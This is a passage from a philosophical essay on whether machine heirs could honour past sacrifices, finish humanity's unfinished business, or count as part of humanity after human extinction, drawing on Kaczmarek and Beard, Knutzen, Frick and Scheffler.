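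In Kaczmarek and Beard's main example, Jeff will die without a transplant, so a stranger called Michael gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Kaczmarek and Beard think that Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting the sacrifice. More generally, suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that she had no duty to make, and reasonably expects it to let others achieve a greater good. On their view, the beneficiaries wrong her if they fail to promote that good.

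Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that it is unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that we can betray the trust of people we never made an agreement with. If you give your neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will pay for their children's education, and they redo the kitchen instead, she thinks they have not betrayed your trust. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours have betrayed it, but perhaps with good reason, since giving up the kitchen might be too much to ask. They add that sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile, so they don't need a sharp line between wasted and worthwhile ones.

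Nobody in the childless world chose infertility, so nobody is wasting the sacrifices as Jeff did. But if the last people could build machines that would bring more good out of those sacrifices, they might have a duty to try. Whether machines could fulfil our duty for us depends on whether it is like repaying a loan, which anybody can do for you, or like apologising, which you have to do yourself. The duty to make the most of a sacrifice is more like the loan, because what matters is how much good comes of it.

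Kaczmarek and Beard say that we should respond to the moral reasons that a sacrifice creates, not to the wishes, dreams and hopes of the person who made it. The indifferent machines would exist only because earlier people fought plagues, built schools and prevented wars. If the machines' happiness is a good that those sacrifices made possible, it would make the sacrifices more worthwhile even if the machines never thought about us. Crocker, by contrast, thinks that if Amy leaves money for veterinary research, we should honour the bequest because it is what Amy wanted. On that view, machines that turned an unfinished cathedral into a data centre might fail the masons, however happy the machines were.

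Machines might also have reason to be grateful to past humans. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. Many of us wouldn't exist if he had acted differently, so, as with Derek Parfit's energy policies, we can't say that his decision made us better off. Kaczmarek and Beard note that we are grateful to him anyway. A machine could be grateful for the same reason, since a nuclear war might well have stopped anyone from building it. It wouldn't matter that Petrov wasn't thinking of machines, since he wasn't thinking of any particular child born in 2010 either.

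The machines would not owe us everything, however. Kaczmarek and Beard say that people cannot oblige others to make a greater sacrifice than they made themselves, and that duties to the past should broadly fit our own interests and our idea of a good life. A machine might have to spare some electricity for a museum, but it wouldn't have to spend its life as a curator. On this account, it would also owe little to the well-paid engineers who built it, because they gave up little.

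Some duties to the dead arise from wrongs done to them. Stemplowska argues in *Duties to the Dead* that an injustice can be mitigated after the victim has died, so the living sometimes have a duty to mitigate it. The devoted machines could clear the name of a woman whom a court had hanged for witchcraft. They would be poorly placed to apologise to her unless they had taken over the court's institutions, as a modern government has when it apologises for an earlier one.

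### Finishing the business

It might be worth finishing what earlier people began even if nobody owes it to them. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story ended soon, because it has been exciting and includes long endeavours that are still unfinished. Knutzen (2023) develops this idea in *Unfinished Business*. He thinks Scheffler puts too much emphasis on preservation, as if each generation might as well hope that culture never changes. Knutzen thinks good cultural developments matter in themselves, and that we seem to be only at the beginning of them. Our ancestors took about a million years to get from the earliest flaked stones to hand axes, and people can now edit genes.

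Knutzen doesn't think justice can be the main reason for humanity to continue. If there are people, they need enough to eat, but that isn't a reason to make sure people exist. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason. His chief example of unfinished business is science, in which no individual could have got far alone.

By this standard the devoted machines would be good heirs, because they would add to our science and not just store it. The indifferent machines are a harder case. They would presumably do some science too, and since atoms behave the same way whoever studies them, they might eventually discover everything we had wanted to know. But it seems absurd to say that this alone would finish our work, because then aliens in another galaxy might already have finished it. It apparently matters that the heirs take up the work from us, and machines can do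 that as well as great-grandchildren can.

Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, questions Knutzen's claim that further progress would make our history more meaningful. Masny argues that if a history is meaningful in the way a person's life is, our reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from those Knutzen gives. Schubert, for instance, left a famous symphony unfinished, and few people would say his life had less meaning because of it.

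### Would it still be humanity?

Even if the devoted machines kept every book, completed every cathedral and spoke every language, something valuable might still be missing. Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity itself has final value, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity into the future. His argument doesn't depend on maximising the number of happy lives. If he is right, even excellent heirs might not make up for the loss of humanity, just as a better painting would not fully make up for losing the one that G. A. Cohen wanted to keep.

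This objection to replacement depends on what humanity is. Kaczmarek and Beard quote a passage in which Frick imagines that each generation of humans dies and vanishes without trace before the next appears. The species would survive, but our sense of history, our traditions and the relationships between parents and children would not, and Frick thinks much of humanity's unique value would be lost. The survival of the species may be necessary to preserve that value, but for Frick it is not enough.

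However, *‘Humanity’* suggests that people often seem to think of humanity as a corporate body, independent of its individual members. An orchestra can replace all its players over a century and remain the same orchestra, because each newcomer joins players who are already there. If humanity is like an orchestra, machines might be able to join it, and they would have a reasonable claim to membership if they had lived and worked with people for generations. Their claim would be much weaker if they took up human culture only after everyone had died, just as musicians who found the scores of a defunct orchestra would be a different orchestra playing the same music. Even machines that had joined humanity might have no parents or children, and so lack one of the things that Frick values.

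### Do our heirs owe it to us to like Bach?

It may seem presumptuous to want machines to share our values. We don't think our great-great-grandparents had a right to our agreement, so we may have no right to the machines' agreement either. Scheffler's own account of valuing is open to this objection. He says that when we value something, we "arrogate to ourselves the authority" to judge how the future should unfold, and to arrogate something is to take it without a right to it.

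The best reply is that we can have hopes for our heirs without having a claim on them. A father who loves the violin will probably want his daughter to love it too. He will be sad if she gives it up, but he would be wrong to say she had cheated him. The last humans could likewise be sad that indifferent machines would never play their music, even if the machines had no duty to play it. Scheffler's conjecture requires no more than this, because people can lose heart over losing something that nobody owed them.

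The last humans could also choose what kind of heirs to have. Building the devoted machines would not wrong the indifferent ones, who would never exist. Even the devoted machines might stop playing Bach after a thousand years. Shiffrin's view suggests that this loss would be easier to accept if they had listened carefully and found music they had better reason to play than if they had simply neglected his music.
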